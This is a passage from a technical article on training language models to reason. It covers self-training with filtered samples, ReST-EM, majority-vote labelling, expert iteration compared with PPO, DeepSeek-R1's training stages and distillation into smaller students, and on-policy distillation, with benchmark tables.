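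| Model | Human solutions only | With its own samples | With samples from five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 35.9 | 41.7 | 49.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.6 | 47.5 | 51.2 |
| Llama 13B | 43.0 | 49.1 | 51.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 50.0 | 54.8 | 55.3 |
| Llama 33B | 54.6 | 54.5 | 57.9 |
| Llama 65B | 59.3 | – | 59.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.2 | – | 64.8 |

The scores are percentages on GSM8K test problems. The 33-billion-parameter model gained nothing from its own samples. On average, nearly 89 of its 100 attempts at each training problem were correct, but they contained only 2.78 distinct reasoning paths, which suggests that it had memorised the human solutions. Sampling at a higher temperature raised the number of paths to 4.77. The last column shows scores after training on the pooled solutions of the five smallest models. The gains in this column shrink from 13.2 points for the weakest model to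 1.6 for the strongest. For the 7B models, this training is partly ordinary distillation, since some of the solutions came from larger models.

Yuan and colleagues estimated that sampling and retraining use roughly a ten-thousandth as much computation as pretraining, but they still concluded that better pretraining is the more fundamental way to improve. These scores are now useful only for comparing methods, because GPT-4 reached 92.0 per cent on the same test in 2023.

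### ReST-EM

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) combined heavy sampling with repeated rounds and tested this on larger models and harder problems. They call the method ReST-EM because it is a case of expectation-maximization, a statistical procedure for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. Here the solutions are hidden, since the training set has only questions and a way to check solutions.

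With rewards of 0 and 1, the derivation is short. Let $r(x,y)$ be 1 if output $y$ solves problem $x$. The model's chance of success is

$$P_\theta(x) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y).$$

The aim is to raise $\log P_\theta(x)$, but nobody can sum over every possible output. So take any distribution $q$ over correct outputs. Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, gives a lower bound:

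$$\log P_\theta(x) \;\ge\; \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{q(y)} =: L(\theta, q).$$

Each round improves this bound in two steps.

- The E-step holds the model fixed at $\theta_t$ and finds the best $q$, which is $q(y) = p_{\theta_t}(y \mid x)\,r(x,y) / P_{\theta_t}(x)$. This is the model's own distribution with the wrong outputs deleted and the rest scaled up to sum to 1. In practice, developers sample from the model and filter.
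- The M-step holds $q$ fixed and finds the best $\theta$. Only $\sum_y q(y)\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ depends on $\theta$, so this is ordinary fine-tuning on the samples that passed.

In the algebra example, the E-step gives the three accepted solutions a weight of one third each, and the M-step trains on them. With the best $q$, the bound equals $\log P_{\theta_t}(x)$ exactly. The M-step can only raise it, so

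$$\log P_{\theta_{t+1}}(x) \ge L(\theta_{t+1}, q) \ge L(\theta_t, q) = \log P_{\theta_t}(x).$$

The log success rate, summed over the training problems, therefore never falls from one round to the next. This guarantee requires exact steps and covers only the training problems. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) points out that a model trained on a finite pool of samples can overfit to the particular solutions in it.

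In STaR's derivation, training raises the success rate $P$, while in this one it raises $\log P$. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several popular methods differ mainly in this choice of scale, which determines how much weight each problem gets. An extra percentage point of success counts equally on every problem under $P$, but under $\log P$ it counts ten times as much on a problem the model solves 5 per cent of the time as on one it solves half the time. For GRPO, the group-based method that divides rewards by their standard deviation, the ratio is about 2.3.

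The logarithm also has a link to pass@k. It expands as

$$\log P = -\Big[(1-P) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-P)^2 + \tfrac{1}{3}(1-P)^3 + \cdots\Big],$$

and $(1-P)^k$ is the chance that $k$ attempts all fail. Ordinary reinforcement learning, as *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes, optimises only the first term, and that paper's method uses extra samples to bring in the later ones. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any scale to the plain one.

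### What repeated rounds added

Singh and colleagues trained Google's PaLM 2 models on 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset and 2,342 introductory programming tasks from the APPS dataset. In each round the model wrote 32 solutions per mathematics problem or 64 per programming task. The researchers checked the mathematics against known answers and the programs against test cases, then added at most 10 correct solutions per problem to the training set. This cap moves the weighting some way towards the logarithmic scale, because a problem solved in 30 of 32 attempts supplies five times as many examples as one solved twice, instead of fifteen times as many.

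Like STaR, ReST-EM retrains the original model every round. Continuing to train the previous round's model gave similar results on APPS but much worse ones on HumanEval, a separate programming test. Singh and colleagues left out rationalization because in their early trials it produced many more solutions with a right answer but wrong reasoning.

On MATH, the larger PaLM 2 model solved 41 per cent of test problems after two rounds and 41.9 per cent after three. To test whether repeating rounds mattered, Singh and colleagues also ran a single round with three times as many solutions per problem, which reached 40.3 per cent. Sampling again from an improved model therefore beat sampling more from the old one, but by only 1.6 points. In another of their tests, a model trained on 4,000 problems did slightly worse than one trained on 2,000. They took this as a sign of random variation between runs,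 which were too expensive to repeat.

On APPS, by contrast, most of the gain came in the first round, and test accuracy fell in the second. Accuracy on the training problems rose steadily, which suggests overfitting, and APPS has only about a third as many problems as MATH. Later studies have run many more rounds, with mixed results.

The trained model also had a higher pass@k than the original at every $k$ tested, usually with the biggest difference at a single attempt. With majority voting over 64 samples on MATH, it scored 48.82 per cent, compared with 44.02 for the original. This result matches the second of the three claims, that an amplified $M_1$ beats an amplified $M_0$ on the same budget. However, much of the gap described in the first claim remained, as single answers still fell short of what many samples could reach.

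Model-written solutions also made better training material than human ones. Singh and colleagues took about 5,000 MATH problems for which the model had found at least one correct solution. They trained one copy of the model on one human-written solution per problem and another on one model-written solution per problem. The copy trained on model-written solutions did better. They guess that a model learns more easily from text similar to what it would write anyway. The comparison leaves out every problem the model could not solve, where human solutions would add the most.

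### Labels from a majority vote

All these methods need an answer key. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) did without one in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* by treating the model's most common answer to each question as correct. They had PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, write 32 traces for each training question, then trained it on the traces that ended in the most common answer.

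In one question, a meal consists of a $10 appetizer, four $20 entrees and a 20 per cent tip. Two of three sample traces reach $108. The third omits the appetizer and reaches $96, so majority voting discards it. Developers can also use the vote to judge how far to trust a label. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which introduced this kind of voting, suggests treating low agreement as a sign of low confidence. On GSM8K, Huang and colleagues likewise found that answers with more votes were more often right, and that wrong answers that won the vote tended to have few votes.

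| PaLM on GSM8K, per cent correct | Single answer | Vote over many traces |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.5 | 74.4 |
| After training | 73.5 | 82.1 |

One round of distillation raised the accuracy of the model's single answers by 17.0 points, nearly closing the 17.9-point gap between the original model's single answers and its voted answers. Voting added another 8.6 points to the new model's accuracy. Training on six sets of questions at once also improved results on six other tests, including a rise from 35.8 to 39.0 per cent on a set of algebra questions. The reasoning traces were important, because accuracy with step-by-step prompting reached only 61.6 per cent when the training data held just the voted answers.

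Huang and colleagues ran one round, and running more could be risky because if a model makes the same mistake in most of its attempts, the vote labels the mistake as correct and training strengthens it. Voting also relies on varied attempts, and the model's output was less varied after training, so it needed a higher sampling temperature to get the best results from voting.

### Comparison with other reinforcement learning

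Sampling, filtering and retraining is a simple form of expert iteration that uses repeated sampling instead of tree search. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the most common reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models. PPO samples a small batch, makes a limited update that also uses the failures, and samples again from the updated model. In the study, expert iteration drew 96 samples per training question before each retraining.

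The table gives accuracy for the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 on GSM8K and on SVAMP, an easier set of word problems. The reward in PPO was 1 for a correct final answer.

| Test and starting point | Before (7B / 13B) | Expert iteration | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, trained on human solutions | 41 / 48 | 48 / 53 | 44 / 51 |
| GSM8K, no human solutions | 5 / 3 | 31 / 40 | 32 / 41 |
| SVAMP, no human solutions | 6 / 5 | 58 / 69 | 44 / 51 |

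Expert iteration beat PPO in two of the three comparisons and lost the other by a point. It generally used more samples, but PPO processes samples more slowly, and with models trained on human solutions both methods took about a day. Cutting expert iteration from 96 samples per question to 4 lowered its score by only a few points and made it about as sample-efficient as PPO. Rewarding intermediate steps helped neither method. As in STaR and ReST-EM, restarting training from the pretrained model each round was crucial. A third approach, which labelled each step good or bad and then asked the model for good ones, did worse than expert iteration.

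Models that had trained on human solutions levelled off after two rounds, and the others after four or five. Havrilla and colleagues think the methods perform alike because none of them explores much. For the 7B model, expert iteration raised pass@96 on GSM8K from 72 to 80 per cent. Part of that rise only undid damage from over-training, since a model that had trained on the human solutions for half as long already scored 76.

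They add that the result may not carry over to tasks where the reward comes from a model of human preferences. Earlier studies found that PPO did better on those tasks. Such a reward can be wrong, and PPO penalises a model for moving far from its starting point, while expert iteration does not.

### How developers use these steps now

Developers now often combine the two approaches. Lambert calls rejection sampling one of the most widely used and least documented methods in its area, and notes that it can follow either instruction training or reinforcement learning. Most published examples come from smaller or specialised models, so they may not represent what the leading laboratories do.

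*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for agents that act in the physical world, places rejection sampling between two stages of reinforcement learning. The model from the first stage generates four traces per question. Filters, including a check for agreement among the four, leave about a million traces, and a clean pretrained checkpoint is trained on them before the second stage. The report's reason for this step is that reinforcement learning sharpens reasoning but is expensive to scale up. *EvolveSearch* (2025) repeats a similar cycle for an agent that searches the web. After each stage of reinforcement learning, it trains the base model on the high-reward attempts from that stage, favoring those that used the search tool most.

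*Aryabhata* (2025), a model for the mathematics in an Indian engineering entrance exam, was trained with fine-tuning on easier problems and reinforcement learning on harder ones. Its developers sampled four solutions to each question and fine-tuned the model on the correct ones, starting with questions it solved all four times and moving on to those it solved once. They saved the questions it never solved for reinforcement learning, when the model, now stronger from fine-tuning, might occasionally get one right.

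## What does a small model gain from a large model's reasoning traces?

STaR and ReST-EM can only train a model on solutions that it already finds at least occasionally. Traces from a larger model can supply some of the solutions it never finds. The best-documented example is DeepSeek-R1, whose developers trained six smaller models on text from its own training. The strongest of these nearly matched DeepSeek-R1 on competition mathematics. Very small models do much worse, and some score lower after training on a larger model's traces than before.

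### The stages of DeepSeek-R1

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of which are active for each token. They trained it with reinforcement learning alone to produce their first reasoning model, R1-Zero. During training, the model generated 16 answers to each question, and a program rewarded correct answers and correct formatting. Over 10,400 training steps, its score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew longer, and words that signal reconsideration, such as "wait" and "mistake", became five to seven times as frequent.

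R1-Zero had no worked solutions to copy during this training, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages used to train V3-Base included many answers written by OpenAI's models. V3-Base may therefore have acquired some of those models' knowledge indirectly.

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so the developers trained the final model, R1, by alternating fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. This produced three intermediate checkpoints.

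| Model | Starting point | Training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | V3-Base | Reinforcement learning | 77.9 |
| Dev1 | V3-Base | Fine-tuning on thousands of edited R1-Zero traces | 59.0 |
| Dev2 | Dev1 | Reinforcement learning | 74.0 |
| Dev3 | V3-Base | Fine-tuning on 800,000 samples, mostly from Dev2 | 78.1 |
| R1 | Dev3 | Reinforcement learning | 79.8 |

Both fine-tuning stages went back to V3-Base, much as STaR returns to its original model.

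To create training data for Dev1, the developers used R1-Zero to generate several traces for each of a few thousand prompts. They kept the correct, readable ones, used another model to tidy the language, and had people check the results. Dev1 followed instructions far better than R1-Zero but scored 18.9 points lower on AIME. Guo and colleagues attribute the lower score to the small training set.

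The step from Dev2 to Dev3 is close to one round of the amplify-then-distill loop. Dev2 generated several reasoning traces for each question, a check removed those with wrong answers, and a fresh copy of V3-Base was trained on the rest to produce Dev3. Dev3 scored 4.1 points higher than Dev2 on AIME, which is little more than one problem in 30. On MATH-500, an easier set of competition problems, the score fell from 95.9 to 95.4. The training set also contained other material, so the filtered traces may not explain the whole gain on AIME.

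Over the full sequence, mathematics improved very little. R1 scored 1.9 points more than R1-Zero on AIME, but scores fell from 88.1 to 78.8 on a Chinese mathematics olympiad and from 75.8 to 71.5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The large gains were in programming and general usefulness. Scores rose from 50.0 to 65.9 on the programming test LiveCodeBench and from 24.7 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval, in which another model judges open-ended answers.

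### The 800,000 samples and the students

Dev3's developers also used its training set to teach smaller models. About 600,000 of the 804,745 samples are reasoning traces, nearly all on mathematics and code. The rest cover tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions. The developers removed traces that had wrong answers, mixed languages or contained long paragraphs. Samples average 5,355 tokens, for a total of about 4.3 billion.

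Guo and colleagues fine-tuned six open models from the Qwen and Llama families on this set for two or three passes, without reinforcement learning. They describe the students as distilled from R1, but they also report that the reasoning traces came from the first reinforcement-learning stage, which ended with Dev2. The table therefore includes Dev2 for comparison. All scores are percentages, and each vote is over 64 answers.

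| Model | AIME 2024, single answer | AIME 2024, vote | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9 | 52.7 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5 | 83.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama 8B student | 50.4 | 80.0 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 14B student | 69.7 | 80.0 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6 | 83.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 70B student | 70.0 | 86.7 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
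| Dev2 | 74.0 | – | 70.7 | 63.5 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 86.7 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 13.4 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The 32B student scored within 1.4 points of Dev2 on AIME, which strongly supports the claim that a student can approach its teacher. It was further behind in science and programming, by 8.6 and 6.3 points. The gains can be uneven. The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but much lower than GPT-4o on the other two tests. It also had a head start in mathematics, because the 1.5B and 7B students began as versions of Qwen specialised in mathematics.

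Distillation saved less computation than the parameter counts suggest. The 32B student has about a twentieth of the teacher's parameters and so needs far less memory. But the teacher uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so the two models do almost the same amount of arithmetic per token. The 7B student does about a fifth as much. Its single answers are far worse than the 32B student's, but both students score 83.3 per cent with a vote over 64 answers.

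### Distillation against reinforcement learning at 32B

A small model could also learn without a teacher, through reinforcement learning, as R1-Zero did. Guo and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-32B, the same model they had used to make their 32B student. They trained it for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science, with 512 attempts per step, or over five million attempts.

| Test | Own reinforcement learning | Distilled |
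|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 |

This result clearly favours distillation for a developer who already has good traces. But the teacher learned to write those traces through reinforcement learning, so the experiment compares running reinforcement learning on a 32B model with running it on a 671B model and distilling the result into a smaller one. It therefore does not show that imitation is a better way to learn than reinforcement learning.

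The comparison also leaves out the cost of training the teacher. R1-Zero took 101,000 H800 GPU-hours, and producing the fine-tuning data took another 5,000. Guo and colleagues put the total for R1-Zero and R1 at $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour and excluding the pretraining of V3-Base. But one teacher can serve many students, so the cost per student may still be low.

Reinforcement learning on small models gave mixed results. In early trials, DeepSeek's 7B and 16B models made no meaningful progress on AIME, and their answers became repetitive as they grew longer. A 7B Qwen mathematics model did improve, reaching 22.3 per cent, compared with 7.9 per cent for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. Guo and colleagues think going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

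Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, reached a similar result with far less data. They collected all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, had R1 write one trace for each, and trained Qwen2.5-32B on the traces. The student scored 61.2 per cent on AIME 2024, up from 16.8. Other teams had trained three models from the same base by reinforcement learning, using 8,000 to 57,000 problems, and these scored between 27.3 and 50.6. On GPQA Diamond the student scored 60.0, up from 34.9, although its training problems were all mathematics. The best of the other three scored 57.7 on that test.

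### Which traces teach best

*Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 1,000 controlled experiments for OpenThoughts, a project that builds open training sets. In each experiment, the researchers changed one choice about how to make the training set, built a set of 31,600 examples and fine-tuned the same 7B Qwen model on it. The scores below are averages over eight tests of mathematics, code and science.

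| Choice | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Source of code questions | Best source, 38.8 | Worst source, 21.6 |
| Number of code sources | Best two, 41.3 | Best sixteen, 36.4 |
| Selecting answers to mathematics questions | At random, 41.6 | Checked by a GPT model, 40.0 |
| Teacher for code questions | QwQ-32B, 44.2 | DeepSeek-R1, 42.3 |

The choice of questions mattered most, and picking ones that a model rated as difficult or answered at length helped. Having the teacher answer each question 16 times worked about as well as collecting more questions, so developers can easily enlarge a training set this way.

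Checking the answers made no significant difference, which is surprising given how much STaR and its successors depend on it. Hu and colleagues did not check R1's answers, and about 15 per cent of those in their training set were wrong. A likely explanation is that a strong teacher's trace may contain useful steps even when the final answer is wrong, while a model learning from its own attempts needs the check to separate its better reasoning from its worse.

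Guha and colleagues found that the best teacher was QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model from the Qwen family, even though R1 beats it by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and 23 on an Indian engineering entrance exam. With QwQ-32B as the teacher and 1.2 million examples, their 7B model averaged 55.3 per cent over twelve tests, compared with 42.9 for DeepSeek's 7B student. The two students began as different versions of Qwen, so the data may not account for the whole difference. Other teams raised the average of DeepSeek's student to 51.6 and 52.9 by adding reinforcement learning, so distillation does not set the upper limit on a small model's score.

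Two projects from 2025, s1 and LIMO, drew attention for using only about a thousand carefully chosen problems with detailed solutions. The LIMO paper argued that a well-pretrained model already has the knowledge it needs, and that a few good examples can show it how to reason with that knowledge. Hu and colleagues point out that both projects started from a Qwen model that had probably already been through reinforcement learning, which makes it harder to tell what the examples taught. They got good results by training a plain pretrained model on 920 unselected problems. But a larger set can teach more. Guha and colleagues found that 7B models trained on their own data did better than those trained on LIMO or a version of s1, and that accuracy kept rising as they added more of their data.

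The way a teacher reasons also affects its students. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (Li, Xi and colleagues, 2026) compared traces from a later version of R1 with traces from gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. Both teachers had correctly answered the same set of about 500,000 mathematics problems. All four students had higher average scores across five mathematics tests when trained on the gpt-oss-120b traces.

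| Student | R1 traces | gpt-oss-120b traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.4 | 62.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 71.5 | 76.3 |

To look for a cause, Li, Xi and colleagues had another model label each reasoning step. New approaches made up 33.3 per cent of the steps in R1's traces and 22.5 per cent in gpt-oss-120b's. After proposing an approach, R1 moved on to another without working out the first 53 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for gpt-oss-120b. The student trained on R1's traces also jumped between ideas more often than the other student, and sometimes returned to approaches that had already failed.

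Two further experiments support the view that much of this branching is wasted. Deleting a random tenth of the steps from the training traces noticeably hurt students of gpt-oss-120b but made little difference to students of R1. Training the Qwen3 student on only the half of R1's traces with the fewest branching words, such as "perhaps" and "alternatively", raised its average from 57.4 to 59.6. Removing the longest fifth of the traces lowered the average from 57.4 to 54.5, so length alone was not the problem. Selecting traces with fewer branching words closed only about two fifths of the gap between the teachers, which suggests that other differences matter too.

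Developers would not have noticed the problem from the training loss. Students predicted R1's tokens more accurately than the other teacher's, which normally suggests that they are learning well. Li, Xi and colleagues found that R1's traces contain more easily predicted routine tokens, such as the digits in a simple sum. On the words that mark a turn in the reasoning, the losses for the two teachers' traces were fairly close.

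### Style or ability?

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues argued that a model trained to imitate another mostly copies its style. They fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Crowdworkers rated the models' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's, but the models were less accurate about facts, and more targeted tests showed that they had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training data did not cover heavily.

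Reasoning students also copy style. On AIME problems, Hu and colleagues found that their student used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively" about as often as R1, while the base model hardly used them. When they blocked these words to test how much they mattered, the student's score fell from 61.2 to 50.3 per cent on AIME 2024 and from 60.0 to 56.0 per cent on GPQA Diamond. Both scores were still far above the base model's. The student sometimes switched to Chinese to express the same doubts, so its learned habit of reconsidering its work did not depend on particular words.

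Reconsidering seems to help only up to a point. Hu and colleagues found that models that reconsidered more often also scored higher, while Li, Xi and colleagues found that too much branching hurts. The two findings are compatible because the first study compared students with models that seldom changed course, while the second compared two teachers that both changed course often.

The later results answer the 2023 objection for reasoning, at least in larger students. These students learned from complete reasoning traces and were tested on problems with known answers instead of being judged by raters' impressions. Part of their new ability comes from using more computation: Hu and colleagues' student wrote about 14,000 tokens per AIME problem, compared with about 1,100 for the base model. The student's pass@8 was also higher, at 82.7 per cent compared with the base model's 46.9 per cent.

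The results are less informative about factual knowledge, which was the main weakness Gudibande and colleagues found. A set of 920 solved problems can hardly teach much new mathematics, let alone science, so the traces probably helped the student use what it had learned in pretraining. Consistent with this, the 7B OpenThoughts model improved on eleven of its twelve tests. The exception was the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of specialist subjects, where its score fell from 12.7 to 10.2 per cent after training.

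### Students that get worse

Below a certain size, a model can learn less from a better teacher or longer traces than from a weaker teacher or shorter ones. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models of six sizes on solutions to 7,500 competition problems. One comparison used short and long traces from two teachers of the same size, and another used teachers with 3 billion and 72 billion parameters. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests.

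| Student | Short traces | Long traces | 3B teacher | 72B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 19.5 | 14.8 | 20.4 | 16.9 |
| 1.5B | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| 3B | 43.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 | 39.7 |
| 7B | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 | 48.9 |
| 14B | 54.3 | 59.2 | 49.9 | 52.9 |
| 32B | 59.3 | 73.0 | 53.0 | 59.5 |

Long traces helped only students with at least 7B parameters, and the two smallest students did worse with the larger teacher. Mixing one long trace with every four short ones raised the 3B student's score to 45.9, higher than training on either kind alone. Another remedy is to have the student write the traces and the teacher score them.

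The table leaves out how well the students did before training. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase added those scores, using the same data, in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026). In most cases, distillation made the student worse, so many of the table's comparisons show which traces did less damage. The students had already been through instruction training and were probably good at this kind of mathematics. The original experiment also used only problems that both teachers had solved, so the stronger teacher gained no advantage from being able to solve more problems.

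Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 tasks on which the teachers led the untrained students by more than 30 points on average, and built each teacher's training set from every problem it got right. Distillation now helped consistently on 11 tasks in the comparison of a 14B teacher with a 72B one, and on 10 in the comparison of short traces with long ones. The smallest students still tended to do better with the smaller teacher, on 8 of the 11 tasks, but they did better with short traces on only 2 of the 10. When one teacher was far better than the other at a task, its students did better or about as well. Most of these results come from single runs on small test sets. The practical advice is to check first that distillation improves the student at all, and then to prefer the stronger teacher if the difference between teachers is large.

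The amount of data matters too. *Through the Valley* (2025) reports that Gemma3-1B, a small Google model, fell to about a quarter of its original accuracy after training on 8,000 long traces, while its answers became much longer. With more traces, all the models recovered, and larger ones did so faster and more fully. DeepSeek's 1.5B student may have done well on mathematics because it trained on 100 times as many samples as that Gemma model. It also started from a mathematics model, a kind that Li, Yue and colleagues found learns more easily from long traces.

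The most recent study of very small students, *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (November 2026), also used little data. Kim, Jung and colleagues trained three models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on solutions to about 1,000 to 2,300 problems. They made the teachers by blending the weights of a model that reasons at length with those of one that answers briefly, in six proportions. In 41 of 54 teacher-student combinations, the student scored lower after training than before. Even the unblended short-answer teachers made students worse in six of nine cases.

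These students picked up their teachers' style, including how often the teachers used words such as "wait". Kim and colleagues traced much of this style to a few directions in the weight changes from training. Removing those directions largely stopped the hesitant, long-winded writing and left short, complete solutions, but no such edit raised average accuracy above the untrained student's. The 2023 objection still holds for models this small trained on this little data.

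## What changes when the teacher corrects the student's own attempts?

R1's students trained on finished traces, so they learned to predict each token from text the teacher had written, but in use they continue their own text. If a student makes a mistake in one step out of a hundred, 63 per cent of its hundred-step solutions will contain at least one. After a mistake, the student has to continue text of a kind it rarely saw in training. R1's traces include corrections, but of R1's own mistakes, which may differ from a small model's. Anthony, Tian and Barber faced the same problem in Hex, and took their training positions from the apprentice's own games.

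On-policy distillation applies their solution to language models. The student writes an answer, the teacher assigns probabilities to the next token at every point in it, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. "On-policy" means that the current version of the student writes the training text. The teacher doesn't have to write anything, since it can score a finished answer in a single pass.

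### The two objectives

Let $s_t$ be the question plus the text before token $t$, $p$ the teacher's next-token probabilities and $q_\theta$ the student's. Copying traces minimises the cross-entropy on teacher text:

$$L_{\text{copy}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\sum_t \log q_\theta(y_t\mid s_t).$$

On-policy distillation usually minimises the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence on student text:

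$$L_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q_\theta}\sum_t\sum_a q_\theta(a\mid s_t)\,\log\frac{q_\theta(a\mid s_t)}{p(a\mid s_t)},$$

where $a$ runs over the vocabulary. A KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and is zero when they are identical. The reverse version weights each token by the student's probability, and the forward version by the teacher's. Cross-entropy, averaged over the teacher's choices, differs from forward KL only by a constant, so the two give the same training.

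The first step of the algebra problem can illustrate the difference. We use invented probabilities and treat each step as one token. The teacher either factorises or multiplies out the brackets, both of which work, and hardly ever substitutes a number for $\pi$. One student nearly always factorises, while another uses both good methods but substitutes a number far too often.

| | Factorise | Multiply out | Substitute | Cross-entropy | Reverse KL |
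|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | – | – |
| Narrow student | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2.02 | 0.58 |
| Broad student | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.90 |

For the broad student, the reverse KL is

$$2\times 0.30\log\frac{0.30}{0.49} + 0.40\log\frac{0.40}{0.02} = -0.29 + 1.20 \approx 0.90.$$

The narrow student has the higher cross-entropy because it gives only 2 per cent probability to a step the teacher takes half the time, while the broad student has the higher reverse KL because it often takes a step the teacher almost never takes. A student can therefore keep reverse KL low by using one good method and dropping the other.

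A version that uses less compute scores only the token the student wrote, with the reward $\log p - \log q_\theta$. The broad student gets +0.49 for factorising and −3.00 for substituting. Its average score is −0.90, which is the negative of the reverse KL, but any single score is far from that average, so the estimate is noisy. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) shows that this reward gives the gradient of the reverse KL. On-policy distillation is therefore a form of reinforcement learning with a separate reward for each token. In the earlier group of eight attempts, group-based training raised the probability of every token in the bogus solution that put 2 for $\pi$, because its final answer was right. A teacher would give that solution a low score at the step where the substitution begins.

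### Student text or reverse KL?

The usual method changes both the source of the text and the direction of the divergence. Zhao and colleagues tested all four combinations by training a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen student with teachers of 4 and 8 billion parameters. Training on the student's own text raised average accuracy on four mathematics tests by 1.8 points for the same number of training steps. The gain was 3.6 points when training covered up to 4,096 tokens of each answer. Using reverse rather than forward KL divergence added about 2.5 points on average.

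In the longer runs, reverse KL made the student's choices almost deterministic, much like the narrow student's in the table, and its answers often grew towards the length limit. The student also had a lower pass@k on average than with forward KL and was a worse starting point for reinforcement learning. With student text and the 4B teacher, the reverse-KL student's score on MATH-500 fell from about 45 per cent to about 36 during further training, while the forward-KL student's rose from about 40 to 45.

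Mixing the divergences with a large share of forward KL prevented the collapse with little or no loss of accuracy. Training also improved when it started with short stretches of text and lengthened them only while the student's output stayed varied. Compared with training at a fixed 4,096 tokens, this raised average accuracy by 3.6 points and cut the length of answers to about a third.

Training on the student's own text takes more computation because the student has to keep generating new answers, while the teacher's text needs to be written and scored only once. In a comparison at equal computation, using short answers and reverse KL, students trained on teacher text with saved probabilities reached 38 to 40 per cent on MATH-500 well before those trained on student text.

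### How it compares with reinforcement learning

The idea of having an expert label the situations a learner gets into predates language models. In *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Motwani and colleagues (2026) trace it to a method from a 2011 imitation learning paper by Ross and colleagues, which Lin and colleagues adapted to text generation in 2020. In 2023, Agarwal and colleagues combined teacher text, student text and several divergences in one framework, generalized knowledge distillation. Around the same time, Gu and colleagues developed the reverse-KL version for language models.

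Two 2025 reports, one on Alibaba's Qwen3 models and one from the company Thinking Machines Lab, made the method popular for reasoning. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) summarises their results as matching the accuracy of reinforcement learning at about a tenth of the cost.

A more recent comparison also favours distillation. In *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models on mathematics, with a 4B Qwen model as the teacher, and averaged their scores over eight tests.

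| Student | Before | Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 9.3 | 24.4 | 27.4 |
| 1.7B | 22.5 | 30.8 | 39.4 |

The teacher had already been trained with reinforcement learning on problems from the same collection. As with R1's students, the figures don't include the teacher's own training. The larger student gained more from having a teacher, perhaps because it could follow more of the teacher's corrections.

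### Merging specialists into one model

The method's largest use has been combining several models of the same size. Reinforcement learning on one kind of task can damage performance on another. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe this happening to an NVIDIA model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token, which they trained on one group of tasks after another. Training with checkable rewards often shortened its reasoning traces, which could hurt its mathematics, and training on human preferences could make it worse at following instructions.

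To fix this, they used earlier checkpoints from the same project as teachers. The mathematics teacher was the model before any reinforcement learning. A second teacher had trained on human preferences, and a third on instruction following, science questions and tool use. The student answered prompts from all these areas, and the teacher for each area scored the student's tokens. Since all the models came from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, they shared a vocabulary and wrote in similar ways.

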